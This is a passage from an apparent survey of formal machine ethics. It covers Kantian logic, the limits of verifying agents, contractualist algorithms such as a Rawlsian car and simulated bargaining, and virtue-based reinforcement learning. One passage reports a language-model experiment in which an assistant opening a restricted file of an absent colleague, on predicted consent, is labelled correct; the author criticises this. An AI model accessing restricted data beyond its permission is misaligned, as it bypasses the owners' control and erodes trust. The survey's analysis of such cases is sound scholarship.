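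To universalise it, the logic replaces names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", and anyone named only in the act becomes "someone":

∀a (Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b Does(a, falsePromise(b))).

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes someone a false promise. A maxim is impermissible if an agent contradicts herself by willing both the maxim and its universal law.

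The proof uses three rules about rational agents:

- *Closure*: an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- *Consistency*: an agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
- *Means*: an agent who acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of that purpose.

It also needs three facts, which Olson supplies by hand:

- *B1*: someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
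- *B2*: promising to repay brings travel money only if the other person believes the promise.
- *B3*: people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

| Line | Karli wills that… | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise | Universal law |
| 2 | someone makes a false promise | Line 1, B1, closure |
| 3 | nobody believes promises to repay | Line 2, B3, closure |
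| 4 | promising to repay never brings anyone travel money | Line 3, B2, closure |
| 5 | her false promise to Jan does not bring her travel money | Line 4, applied to Karli and Jan |
| 6 | she acts on her maxim | Maxim |
| 7 | her false promise to Jan brings her travel money | Line 6, means, closure |

Lines 5 and 7 violate consistency, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson proves two other results in the same way. Karli may not murder a rival candidate in order to get a job and hold it securely, because if everyone did this, somebody would murder her too. She also may not refuse ever to help anyone in order to have more leisure, because everyone needs some help to stay alive, and an agent has to be alive to will anything.

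In the leisure case, the contradiction involves a condition for willing anything at all, rather than the maxim's own purpose, as in the other cases. Kantians use this difference to separate *imperfect* duties, such as helping some people sometimes, from *perfect* duties, which specify exactly what to avoid. The logic can therefore classify duties as perfect or imperfect, as well as derive them.

Including the purpose also lets the logic distinguish acts that look alike. A surgeon may cut a willing patient to save her life, because surgery would still save lives if all surgeons acted this way. A rule against causing harm would need an explicit exception for surgery.

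### How much moral judgment remains

Olson claims that the logic can evaluate these maxims "without built-in moral intuition", given enough factual knowledge. No axiom mentions lying or murder, but the verdicts still depend on the facts and descriptions that somebody enters.

According to B3, a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises to repay. Real lenders still lend even though they know that some borrowers lie. If the designer adds one actual false promise to the logic's facts, B3 and B2 imply that no one ever gets travel money by promising to repay it. An honest borrower's maxim then fails just as Karli's does. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and suggests adding quantifiers such as "few" and "most". The designer would then have to estimate how many false promises it takes to destroy trust, and how many people would make them if Karli's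 maxim were a universal law.

The verdict depends on the agent's purpose as well as the facts. The murder proof works because Karli wants to hold the job *securely*. If she instead hated Jan and wanted only Jan's death, murder would still achieve her purpose even if everyone murdered the people they wanted dead. Unless the facts included someone who wanted Karli dead, there would be no contradiction, and the logic would permit the murder.

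The murder also has many true descriptions. Olson concedes that one of them, "karli destroys a collection of cells", might pass the test. Singh's version includes circumstances, so it faces the *tailoring objection* that one can add irrelevant details until a bad maxim passes. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes because so few people have that name. Olson avoids this by excluding circumstances, but some circumstances are morally relevant.

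In a famous example, a murderer comes to your door and asks where his intended victim is. Critics of Kant argue that his theory forbids you to lie, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing what people told them. Korsgaard replies that a murderer who hides his intentions is deceiving you, so your maxim is to lie to a liar, which is permissible.

Some critics likewise raise the case of a man who marries another man to share his life. If his maxim begins "When I am a man", it seems to fail Kant's test, since humanity would die out if every man acted on it. According to Singh, Kantians often reply that the correct maxim begins "When I love a man". Both descriptions are true of the same marriage, so a programmer cannot decide which to enter from the facts alone. Singh calls the translation of real situations into maxims an open problem.

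Moral intuition also influenced the choice of axiom. Both Singh and Olson prefer Korsgaard's reading partly because the rival reading does not prohibit murder. The claim that the logic contains no moral intuition is therefore correct only in the sense that nobody wrote a list of forbidden acts. Olson's more cautious statement, that the logic reduces the need for human moral intuition but may not remove it, is easier to defend.

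The logic also does not represent *how* wrong an act is, so Karli's false promise and her murder get the same label. This is consistent with Knoks and Slavkovik's view that wrongness does not come in degrees, but it gives no guidance to a machine that must choose between two forbidden acts. If the designer ranks the worlds, System E can identify the least bad option. However, a ranking contains no amounts, so it cannot determine what risk of a death would justify a lie.

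### From verdicts to behaviour

A logical verdict changes what a machine does only if part of the system acts on it. In 2019, Benzmüller and colleagues proposed a design in which a separate reasoner serves as an ethical governor and checks a planner's suggested actions against the encoded rules. The programs that prove verdicts about double effect could do the same. In an MDP, the designer can use the verdicts to decide which actions to remove.

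Alternatively, a designer can try to prove before deployment that the machine will never break the rules. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) shows that no algorithm can take an arbitrary agent's program and decide correctly whether the agent will always obey a given moral code. Jilk represents a moral code as the set of acceptable histories, each an alternating series of the agent's actions and observations. The theorem applies to codes that are non-trivial, meaning they allow some histories but not all, and viable, meaning an agent who has obeyed the code so far always has an acceptable next action.

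Some program always obeys the code because the code is viable, and some program breaks it because the code is non-trivial. By Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, no algorithm can decide a property of what programs compute if some programs have it and others lack it. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program obeys the code.

For example, suppose a robot runs another program in the background and keeps all its promises unless that program stops, in which case it breaks one. To find out whether the robot always keeps its promises, you would have to find out whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

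The theorem does not rule out verifying particular machines. Jilk accepts that people can prove by hand that a given agent obeys a code, although they must repeat the proof whenever the agent's program changes. If the agent's world is a small MDP, the designer can check every state that the agent's policy can reach. The theorem also does not apply to a filter on individual actions if an algorithm can decide which histories the code allows. Jilk doubts that this is possible when the agent can build successors, because the filter would then have to determine whether the successor's program obeys the code.

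The filter also does not define the words in the rules. A rule against killing needs a definition of killing. Jilk argues that a list of methods of killing will always be incomplete, and that "do not cause a death" leaves the difficulty of defining "cause".

Even when an algorithm exists, it may be too slow. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that following rules takes constant time if the machine already has a table of the right action for every possible input. With thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation, that table would have more than a billion entries. Checking an act against the Golden Rule takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of actions, preferences and other people. For two actions, five preferences and eight billion people, this comes to 80 billion checks, assuming the machine knows everyone's preferences.

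Stenseke also reports results by Felix Lindner and colleagues on how hard it is to decide whether a plan of action is permissible:

| Principle | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Linear time | Doubling the length of the input roughly doubles the work |
| Avoiding harm | co-NP-complete | Every known method can take exponentially long |
| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete | Probably harder still |

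Deontology takes little computation here largely because people have collected the necessary knowledge in advance. Stenseke argues that rules are fast to apply only when this knowledge has already made them reliable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. But these figures describe the worst cases as problems grow, and a courier robot with short plans and few rules may never encounter such a case.

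Another difficulty with Olson's test is that the machine must establish that no contradiction follows from a maxim before permitting it. For logics that can express "everyone" and "someone", no algorithm can always establish this, because a search that has found no contradiction so far might still find one later. The designer must therefore decide what the machine does when time runs out. Olson's default is to treat a maxim as impermissible unless it is proved permissible, so the machine could forbid a harmless act because its prover is slow. The opposite default would permit a harmful act whenever the proof that it is wrong took too long to find.

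## Contractualism as bargaining, choice behind a veil, and comparison of complaints

In Olson's logic, a maxim is wrong if one agent contradicts herself by willing it for everyone. Contractualists instead ask what people with different interests could agree to. A designer who wants to encode contractualism must first decide which kind of agreement counts, and philosophers have proposed three kinds.

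Harsanyi and Rawls imagine people choosing rules for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which place in society they will occupy. Harsanyi gives each chooser an equal chance of every place, so she picks the rules with the highest average welfare. Rawls expects her to use maximin, which picks the rules that make the worst place as good as possible.

In Gauthier's contractarianism, people know who they are and bargain for their own advantage. No one accepts less than she would have without a deal, which is her *no-agreement point*. Let wᵢ be person i's welfare under an option, and dᵢ her welfare at the no-agreement point. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option with the highest product (w₁ − d₁) × … × (w_N − d_N), among those that leave nobody below her dᵢ.

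The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that, for Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. His view uses neither a veil nor a bargain. People object only on their own behalf, and we compare their objections one by one without adding them up. This suggests choosing the option whose greatest individual complaint is smallest, where a complaint is the gap between what someone gets and what she would get under the option best for her.

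### One person loses 10 and a hundred gain 1

Suppose an act costs one person 10 units of welfare and gives a hundred others 1 each, and all of them start at 20.

| Rule | If the agent acts | If it refrains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 20.89 | 20 | Act |
| Best worst position | 10 | 20 | Refrain |
| Nash bargaining from the status quo | One person is 10 below her no-agreement level | Everyone is at that level | Refrain |
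| Smallest greatest complaint | 10 | 1 | Refrain |

Small changes to the case make the last three rules disagree. If the one person started at 50, the worst position would be 21 with the act and 20 without it, so maximin would favour acting, but her complaint would still be 10. Bargainers will also accept the act if the others can compensate her. The Nash solution divides the net gain of 90 equally, leaving everyone 0.89 better off. A bargaining program's verdict can therefore depend on whether its designer included compensation as an option.

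The complaint rule also cannot be stored as one fixed ranking. Suppose option A gives Ann 5 and Bob 0, and option B gives Ann 0 and Bob 4. Bob's complaint against A is 4 and Ann's complaint against B is 5, so the machine picks A. Now add option C, which gives Ann −3 and Bob 9. Bob's complaint against A rises to 9, the greatest complaint against B stays at 5, and Ann's complaint against C is 8. The machine switches to B, which violates Brown's dominance condition.

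### Probabilities behind the veil

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argues that maximin is irrational even for private choices. Suppose you can have a dull job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you must fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you should take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

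Harsanyi finds the same fault when maximin is used to distribute resources. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin gives the drug to the second patient because he is worse off. Harsanyi would give it to the first, who would gain far more.

Rawls objects to using probabilities behind the veil when no evidence supports them. Harsanyi replies that people's choices imply probabilities whether or not they think about them. If you can have $100 if a candidate wins or $100 if he loses, and you choose the first bet, you act as if his chance of winning is at least a half. Someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. In the case of the hundred and one people, a chooser who maximises her expected welfare would refuse the act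 only if her chance of being the loser were above 1 in 11, but only 1 of the 101 places is the loser's.

Rawls also appeals to Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. He thinks we violate it if we pass over the worst-off person because others would gain more. Harsanyi answers that denying someone a resource she had no prior right to does not treat her merely as a means. If it did, letting her trivial need override someone else's urgent one would be a worse violation.

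Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks neither side has made a technical mistake. Rawls's choosers represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's represent an ideal of impersonality. This is a fair defence of Rawls, who was designing the basic institutions of a society. It is a weaker defence of a designer who uses maximin for everyday medical decisions, where cases like the antibiotic arise.

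In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak uses a theory of risk-taking to reach an intermediate position, on which everyone's interests count but those of the relatively worse off count more. The generalised Gini function has the same pattern. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that, for some principles, the choosers could not plausibly have the information that Buchak's equal probabilities require.

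### A Rawlsian car

The philosopher Derek Leben turned maximin into a procedure for driverless cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action and then picks the action with the highest minimum. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case in which four pedestrians step in front of a car with one passenger:

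| | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and go straight | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve into a wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

The car goes straight because the pedestrians' 0.05 is higher than the passenger's 0.01. This loses 2.78 lives on average. If the two values were swapped, the car would swerve.

When the lowest probabilities tie, the car removes the tied value and compares the next lowest, and if the actions still tie, it chooses at random. The choice can depend on whether the car removes every copy of the tied value or only one from each action. Suppose one action leaves two people at 0.05 and one at 0.99, while another leaves one at 0.05 and two at 0.90. If the car removes every 0.05, it compares 0.99 with 0.90 and picks the first action. If it removes one 0.05 from each action, as leximin requires, it compares 0.05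 with 0.90 and picks the second, which is surely what a Rawlsian wants.

One of the three objections Leben considers is that survival probabilities ignore how long people have left to live. He replies that the car could use quality-adjusted life years, although it would then need health data on everyone on the road. Another objection is that the algorithm rewards people for being fragile, since the passenger survives only because hitting the wall is slightly deadlier than being hit by the car. Philosophical Disquisitions reasonably answers that such dilemmas are rare and that people benefit from protecting themselves in every other situation.

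The remaining objection is that the car lets more people die. Leben responds that any moral rule produces counterintuitive results when a machine follows it consistently, and that people behind a thick enough veil might prefer maximin. The second reply is weak because someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 24% chance of surviving if the car goes straight and a 79% chance if it swerves. She would choose to go straight only if she refused to use probabilities at all, yet the algorithm itself relies on probabilities of survival. Keeling also rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017).

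Engineers at the Technical University of Munich later developed a planner for self-driving vehicles in which priority for the worst affected has a smaller role. According to IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles*, it is one of five principles in the planner, which weighs risks across thousands of possible manoeuvres.

### Simulated bargains

Real negotiation is slow, and the people affected are often absent. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system approximate the bargain people would reach, using only as much effort as the case deserves. It might apply a familiar rule, or it might simulate a negotiation. It should pick the method that maximises

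E[Δu₁ × … × Δu_N − C],

where Δuᵢ is person i's gain over what she would have without cooperation, and C is the cost of using the method, including computation and gathering information.

Subtracting a penalty from the Nash product removes its main advantage, which is that people's welfare need not be measured in the same units. Suppose following a rule yields a product of 6 with no penalty, and simulating a bargain yields 10 with a penalty of 5. The rule scores higher, 6 to 5. If we double the scale for one person's welfare, the products become 12 and 20, and the simulation scores higher, 15 to 12, although nobody's interests have changed.

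In their experiment, Levine and colleagues gave four language models written instructions instead of computing this formula. The models were to simulate a bargain if the situation was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate, and otherwise apply a rule. The main test had 240 cases about AI agents. In the 120 "hard" cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone. For example, an assistant could open a file in an absent colleague's restricted folder to secure a $1 million grant. In the 120 "easy" cases, breaking the rule would do serious harm for a small gain.

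All the methods were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard cases, models told to follow rules did badly, while models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but produced the most text. Models that chose their own method were in between on both accuracy and length. o4-mini, the smallest model tested, improved the most compared with simply being asked for an answer.

These results show that models can follow the instructions, but they are poor evidence that simulated bargaining finds the right answer. The "correct" answer was defined as the one that achieved mutual benefit, and the bargaining instructions were to maximise mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights. Breaking the rule was correct in every hard case, so the hard set contains no case where breaking the rule is tempting but the affected person would refuse.

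Some of the labels also assume compensation. In a case from the set used to develop the instructions, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace one of his absent neighbour's flowers with a plastic one. Accepting is labelled permissible. The neighbour would presumably agree for a share of the money, but in the story Hank can spend it however he likes. If he keeps it all, the neighbour loses a flower and gets nothing in return, so the bargain that justified the act never takes place.

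The proposal is more convincing when people have actually consented. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm and a New Year's party that all the neighbours have agreed to. A machine with information about their agreement and the ban's purpose, which is to protect them, can infer that enforcing the ban against the party would help nobody.

### A secret cigarette

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) stays closer to Scanlon. It uses ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules and works out which ones survive attack. Each moral argument states one person's reason, based on a value, such as privacy, that anyone in the same position could invoke.

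In their example, a home assistant knows that one resident has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. Each resident rates how strongly the information bears on two values:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

1. The assistant drops any rating below 2, which removes the partner's privacy.
2. Someone who owns sensitive information that another person would receive has a privacy objection. The smoker therefore has an argument of strength 3 against disclosure.
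3. Someone who receives information can make better-informed choices. The partner therefore has an argument of strength 2 for disclosure.
4. Since 3 beats 2, the assistant keeps the secret.

If the smoker had consented to disclosure, an exception would block the privacy argument and the assistant would tell the partner. Ten housemates with autonomy ratings of 2 would not change the verdict, because the framework never adds reasons together. If the partner's rating were 3, each argument would defeat the other and the assistant would have no answer.

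The result depends mostly on the ratings, which designers would usually have to assign or infer. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that residents could exaggerate their ratings to win, and that the link between a higher rating and a reasonable rejection is still informal. Scanlon also excludes objections that rest on someone's idiosyncratic preferences. The framework uses general values, but the ratings are specific to each person, so an unusually secretive resident gets a stronger objection than an ordinary one.

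### Principles and numbers

Scanlon tests principles for regulating behaviour in general, whereas these programs evaluate one decision at a time. Suppose the agent faces the case of the hundred and one people 101 times, and a different person bears the loss each time. Everyone would lose 10 once and gain 1 a hundred times, for a net gain of 90. An agent that compares complaints act by act refuses every time, so everyone misses that gain. Yet anyone would find it hard to reject a principle permitting the whole series. A designer can fix this by comparing complaints about policies, but she then has to predict who will bear the losses, because a person who lost every time would lose 1,010 and could certainly object.

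Levine and colleagues take the opposite approach, telling the simulated bargainers that their decision need not set a precedent. This makes opening the colleague's file easier to justify. But if assistants opened restricted files whenever they predicted consent, people might stop trusting shared drives. The framework includes a method of imagining everyone acting the same way, but the experiment did not test it.

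Refusing to add complaints causes trouble even in simple rescues. Five swimmers are trapped on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before they drown. Whichever rock the lifeguard chooses, the greatest complaint is one person's death, so the rule gives a tie. Some contractualists accept that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Others reply that one of the five can complain that a coin toss treats her as if she were not there. On their view, the lone swimmer's claim cancels out the claim of one of the other four, and hers remains to break the tie, so the lifeguard should save the five.

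This reply gives an awkward result in the double trolley problem, where each option kills someone who would otherwise live. Cancelling claims one for one favours pushing, because it kills the fewest people. Scanlon can resist this result because he allows people to reject a principle that permits others to kill them, even to save more lives, but the formula leaves out that objection because it includes only how much each person loses.

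Another of Parfit's cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not depend on a tie. Blue and many other people each face 100 days of pain. We can spare Blue all 100 days or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. The greatest complaint is 10 days if we help only Blue and 90 if we help everyone, so the rule requires us to help only Blue, even if there are a million others. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false. In *Justifiability to each person* (2003), he traces such difficulties to the restriction that people may object only on behalf of single individuals.

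Some contractualists would add up smaller complaints only when they are close enough in strength to the largest. This prevents the complaints of millions of interrupted television viewers from outweighing that of one person in agony. Van Gils (2019) argues that every version of this view works only when there are at most two groups of competing claimants. A machine that serves a whole household or city will often face more than two.

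### Reasonableness and the starting point

"Reasonable" is a moral word, so critics suspect Scanlon of arguing in a circle. If people can reject a principle because it permits wrongs, we must know what is wrong before we can apply the test. Contractualists answer that people can't use "it is wrong" as an objection, because wrongness is determined by comparing everyone's objections. Someone can still object to a racist principle for the way it treats her, even if a lottery would impose the same burden. This answers the charge of circularity, but a designer still has to decide which kinds of treatment are objectionable and how much each one counts.

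Bargaining theories depend on the no-agreement point, which is what each person would have without a deal. Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 10 units. If both would have nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If Ann would have 6 and Bob nothing, it gives Ann 8 and Bob 2, even if Ann stole the 6 from Bob. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free from deception, manipulation and coercion, which makes the bargaining fair but does not correct unfair starting positions. Gauthier goes further and excludes advantages that someone gained by making others worse off. To apply this, the designer needs a default for judging who has harmed whom, as she did when measuring harm.

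Bargaining for mutual advantage also gives people no reason to include anyone who has nothing to offer them. Scanlon includes such people because he starts from their equal moral status, but his theory still seems to leave out animals and future people. In the earlier drone and game reserve case, the direct route benefits people by 4 units and harms animals by 10. If only people can object, the drone takes the direct route. Scanlon replies that what we owe to each other is only one part of morality, so a machine that encodes his theory needs something else to protect the animals. The designer could add a simulated party to bargain on their behalf, but she would have to decide what it accepts.

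## Virtue as exemplars, traits and rewards

The theories so far assess acts, principles or outcomes, whereas virtue ethicists assess the person who acts. To be virtuous, she must act well from a *stable character*, so an accountant who is honest only during audits lacks the virtue of honesty. She must also have the right *motive*, unlike someone who donates to look good. And she needs *practical wisdom* (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability, gained from experience, to judge what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle placed virtues between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness.

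In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) describe artificial virtues that require no emotions or consciousness. On their account, a brave rescue robot is one disposed to balance risky choices against safe ones. This makes virtue much easier to program, but it leaves out the motive for acting virtuously.

### Why virtue resists rules

John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody can write down what a virtuous person knows as a set of rules. Suppose a designer tells a care robot to comfort anyone who is upset. A kind person would see that a resident who has just lost her husband wants to be left alone, so the designer adds an exception. But some widows who ask to be alone should not be, so the designer has to qualify the exception too. McDowell's point is that however long the list of rules gets, a case will turn up in which a person of good judgment sees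 that applying it mechanically would be wrong.

Rosalind Hursthouse agrees that no code could replace judgment, but argues that virtue ethicists can still offer guidance. Every virtue and vice supplies a rule, such as "do what is honest" or "do not do what is cruel". These rules seem to conflict when the elderly novelist asks her robot about her bad reviews. Hursthouse would reply that a wise person may see nothing unkind in telling the truth to someone who wants it. She may well be right, but a programmer cannot use a rule about kindness until something else determines what is kind in this case.

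A defender of machine virtue can answer McDowell that a virtuous person has a finite brain, so some finite procedure describes what she does. Nobody has to write the procedure down if a machine can learn it. This is a fair reply, and it explains why most work on artificial virtue uses learning. But the machine learns from a limited number of cases, and many procedures that fit those cases would give different answers in a new one.

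### Learning from exemplars

Hursthouse holds that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances. A designer can take this literally and train a machine on the conduct of admirable people:

1. She chooses the exemplars.
2. She records the situations they face and what they do.
3. She trains a policy to predict what an exemplar would do in each situation.

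She can instead replace the third step with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function under which the exemplars' conduct earns at least as much as any alternative. The machine then trains on that reward. A simpler version of the same idea was used for the self-driving car that could do only what its example journeys showed.

Suppose a nurse always visits Mr Hall first because he is lonely, and his room is also the nearest. A reward for relieving loneliness explains her visits, but so does a reward for going to the nearest room. A reward of 0 for everything also explains them, since no alternative would earn more. If Mr Hall moves upstairs, a robot that learned the loneliness reward will still visit him first, while one that learned the nearest-room reward will start with whoever has his old room. Recordings from other wards would narrow the possibilities, but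 only if the designer thought to record loneliness.

Someone must also decide who counts as an exemplar. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes a formal model by Govindarajulu and co-authors in which an agent chooses its exemplars by admiration. If another agent's actions repeatedly cause it a pleasant emotion because they have consequences it desires, it generalises from that agent's behaviour. The choice therefore depends on what the agent already desires, and an agent that wants to steal would presumably take a skilled thief as its exemplar.

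William Bauer worries that imitators will be only as virtuous as the people they copy. Stenseke is less sure, because a student with better judgment can surpass her teacher, and people also learn what to avoid from bad examples.

### A pull towards a trait

In *affinity-based reinforcement learning*, the designer leaves the reward alone and adds a pull towards a policy that displays the trait. The agent maximises

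J = E[R] − λL,

where R is its total reward and L is the mean squared difference between its action probabilities and those of a chosen policy π₀, called the prior. The number λ sets the strength of the pull.

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues proposed training such agents on games like *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who has a family to feed and is offered bribes. The game suits virtue ethics because its moral choices build up over many routine decisions. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) summarises a later experiment from *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Vishwanath and Omlin, 2024). In a simplified game of this kind, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ rose, and at high values it did so about as often as the prior. This held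 for different probabilities of arrest.

This produces honesty that weakens as the bribe grows. Suppose the prior refuses bribes with probability 0.9, a bribe is worth b, and refusing is worth 0. If the agent refuses with probability p, its objective is b(1 − p) − λ(p − 0.9)², which is highest at p = 0.9 − b/(2λ), or at 0 if that is negative.

| Value of the bribe | Chance of refusing, λ = 5 | Chance of refusing, λ = 50 |
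|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The agent will accept a large enough bribe, as it would under a finite penalty. Even with a very strong pull toward the prior, it also takes one bribe in ten at random, and nobody would call an official with that record honest. Setting the prior to 1 doesn't quite fix this, because the agent then refuses a bribe of size b with probability 1 − b/(2λ), so it still occasionally accepts even tiny bribes. A fixed penalty would stop it from taking any bribe worth less than the penalty.

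### Traits that adjust to feedback

Stenseke gives each agent explicit traits and lets experience change them. In the BridgeWorld simulation, 100 agents live on an island without food. Every day they each cross a bridge to one of four other islands, only one of which has food. Each crossing carries a 10% risk of falling into the water. An agent can ask another where the food is, call for help when it falls in, and beg when it is hungry. Helping brings no immediate benefit, but every agent may need help later. If all agents look after only themselves, more of them die, which is a version of the *tragedy of the commons*.

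Each agent has a number between −1 and +1 for courage, generosity and honesty, set at random to begin with. When another agent makes a request, the following happens:

1. The program passes the request to the matching trait.
2. The trait decides. An agent with honesty above 0 tells the truth if it knows where the food is, and one with generosity above 0 shares its food. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the strength of the current, a random number between −1 and +1.
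3. A reward function scores the act. Stenseke calls this score *eudaimonia*, after Aristotle's word for flourishing.
4. If the score is good, the trait moves further in the direction it already leans. If it is bad, the trait moves the other way.

Stenseke compared three rewards. The selfish one favours refusing to rescue or share, the second favours whatever other agents praise, and the third mixes selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy an exemplar, meaning another agent with the same kind of reward and a higher score. New agents replaced the dead, usually with the average traits of two others. These are the average death rates after 1,000 days, over ten repetitions:

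| Reward | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | – |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The mixed reward did best, and seeking praise was only slightly better than not learning at all. Agents praise every rescue and every gift, so the feedback pushes courage towards recklessness and generosity towards self-sacrifice, which Aristotle would count as vices. The motive is wrong too, since these agents resemble the donor who gives to look good.

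In this model, an exemplar is the agent that scores highest by the designer's standard, so copying exemplars can only spread that standard, whether it is good or bad. In selfish populations, copying led to more deaths because the agents with the highest selfish scores are those that most often refuse to help others.

Courage is the most convincing of the traits because it responds to the danger. A failed rescue drowns both agents, so if nobody else will help, an attempt saves lives on average only when its chance of success is above a half. The chance is above a half exactly when the current is below 0, and an agent with courage of exactly 0 attempts a rescue in just those cases. So the mean between cowardice and recklessness matches what a utilitarian would recommend. Generosity is cruder, because an agent with generosity above 0 gives food to any beggar, even if it will starve as a result.

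Stenseke acknowledges that the model avoids conflicts between virtues by sending each request to a single trait, and that the death rate is a crude, utilitarian measure of success. Stenseke also responds to the objection that the agents are really consequentialists, arguing that their actions come from their character even though outcomes guide their learning. However, one could say the same of any trained policy, including one trained on a purely utilitarian reward.

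### Moral rewards in repeated games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put virtue into the reward itself and compared it with other theories. Two agents repeatedly choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Their payoffs, with the first agent's listed first, are:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Both defect |
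|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, she does better by defecting only if the other player cooperates, and in the Stag Hunt only if the other player defects.

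A selfish agent learns from its own payoff a, while the others learn from moral rewards, some of which also use the opponent's payoff b. The last four columns apply the rewards to the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Agent | Reward in each round | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the opponent cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | a | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | a + b | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
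| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the opponent cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 − \|a − b\| / (a + b) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed virtue | Half equality, half kindness (rescaled to 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Tennant and colleagues paired every type with every type, including its own, in all three games. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and they repeated this 100 times. The agents used Q-learning and observed only the previous pair of moves. They began by acting at random and gradually stopped exploring. In the final round, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents (the "cooperators" below) always cooperated with one another. The other pairings went less well:

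| Pairing | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | Both defect in 100% of runs | Both cooperate in 21% | Both defect in 36% |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect in 100% | Both cooperate in 34% | Both cooperate in 45% |
| Two equality agents | Both defect in 50% | Both defect in 40% | Both defect in 48% |
| Selfish and a cooperator | Selfish agent exploits the other in 100% | Both cooperate in over 40% | Both cooperate in over 55% |

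The equality agent also exploited the cooperators in 15–20% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, although its reward favours cooperating with them. This was a failure of training, since the appendices to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* show that after 50,000 rounds the agent learned to cooperate with them in every run.

Another appendix varies how much the agents explore. When they explored only 5% of the time throughout, pairs of utilitarian agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached each of the four possible outcomes about equally often. Pairs of deontological or kindness agents still cooperated. The same utilitarian reward can therefore produce either cooperation or defection, depending on how the agent was trained.

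The agreement between the cooperators is unsurprising given the payoffs. In all three games, cooperating raises the total payoff whatever the other player does, so the utilitarian reward always favours it. The kindness reward always favours it by definition, and so does the mixed reward with equal weights. The deontological reward never favours defecting. The experiment helps show which rewards leave an agent open to exploitation, but it can hardly distinguish a virtuous agent from a utilitarian one.

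### Equality, kindness and duty

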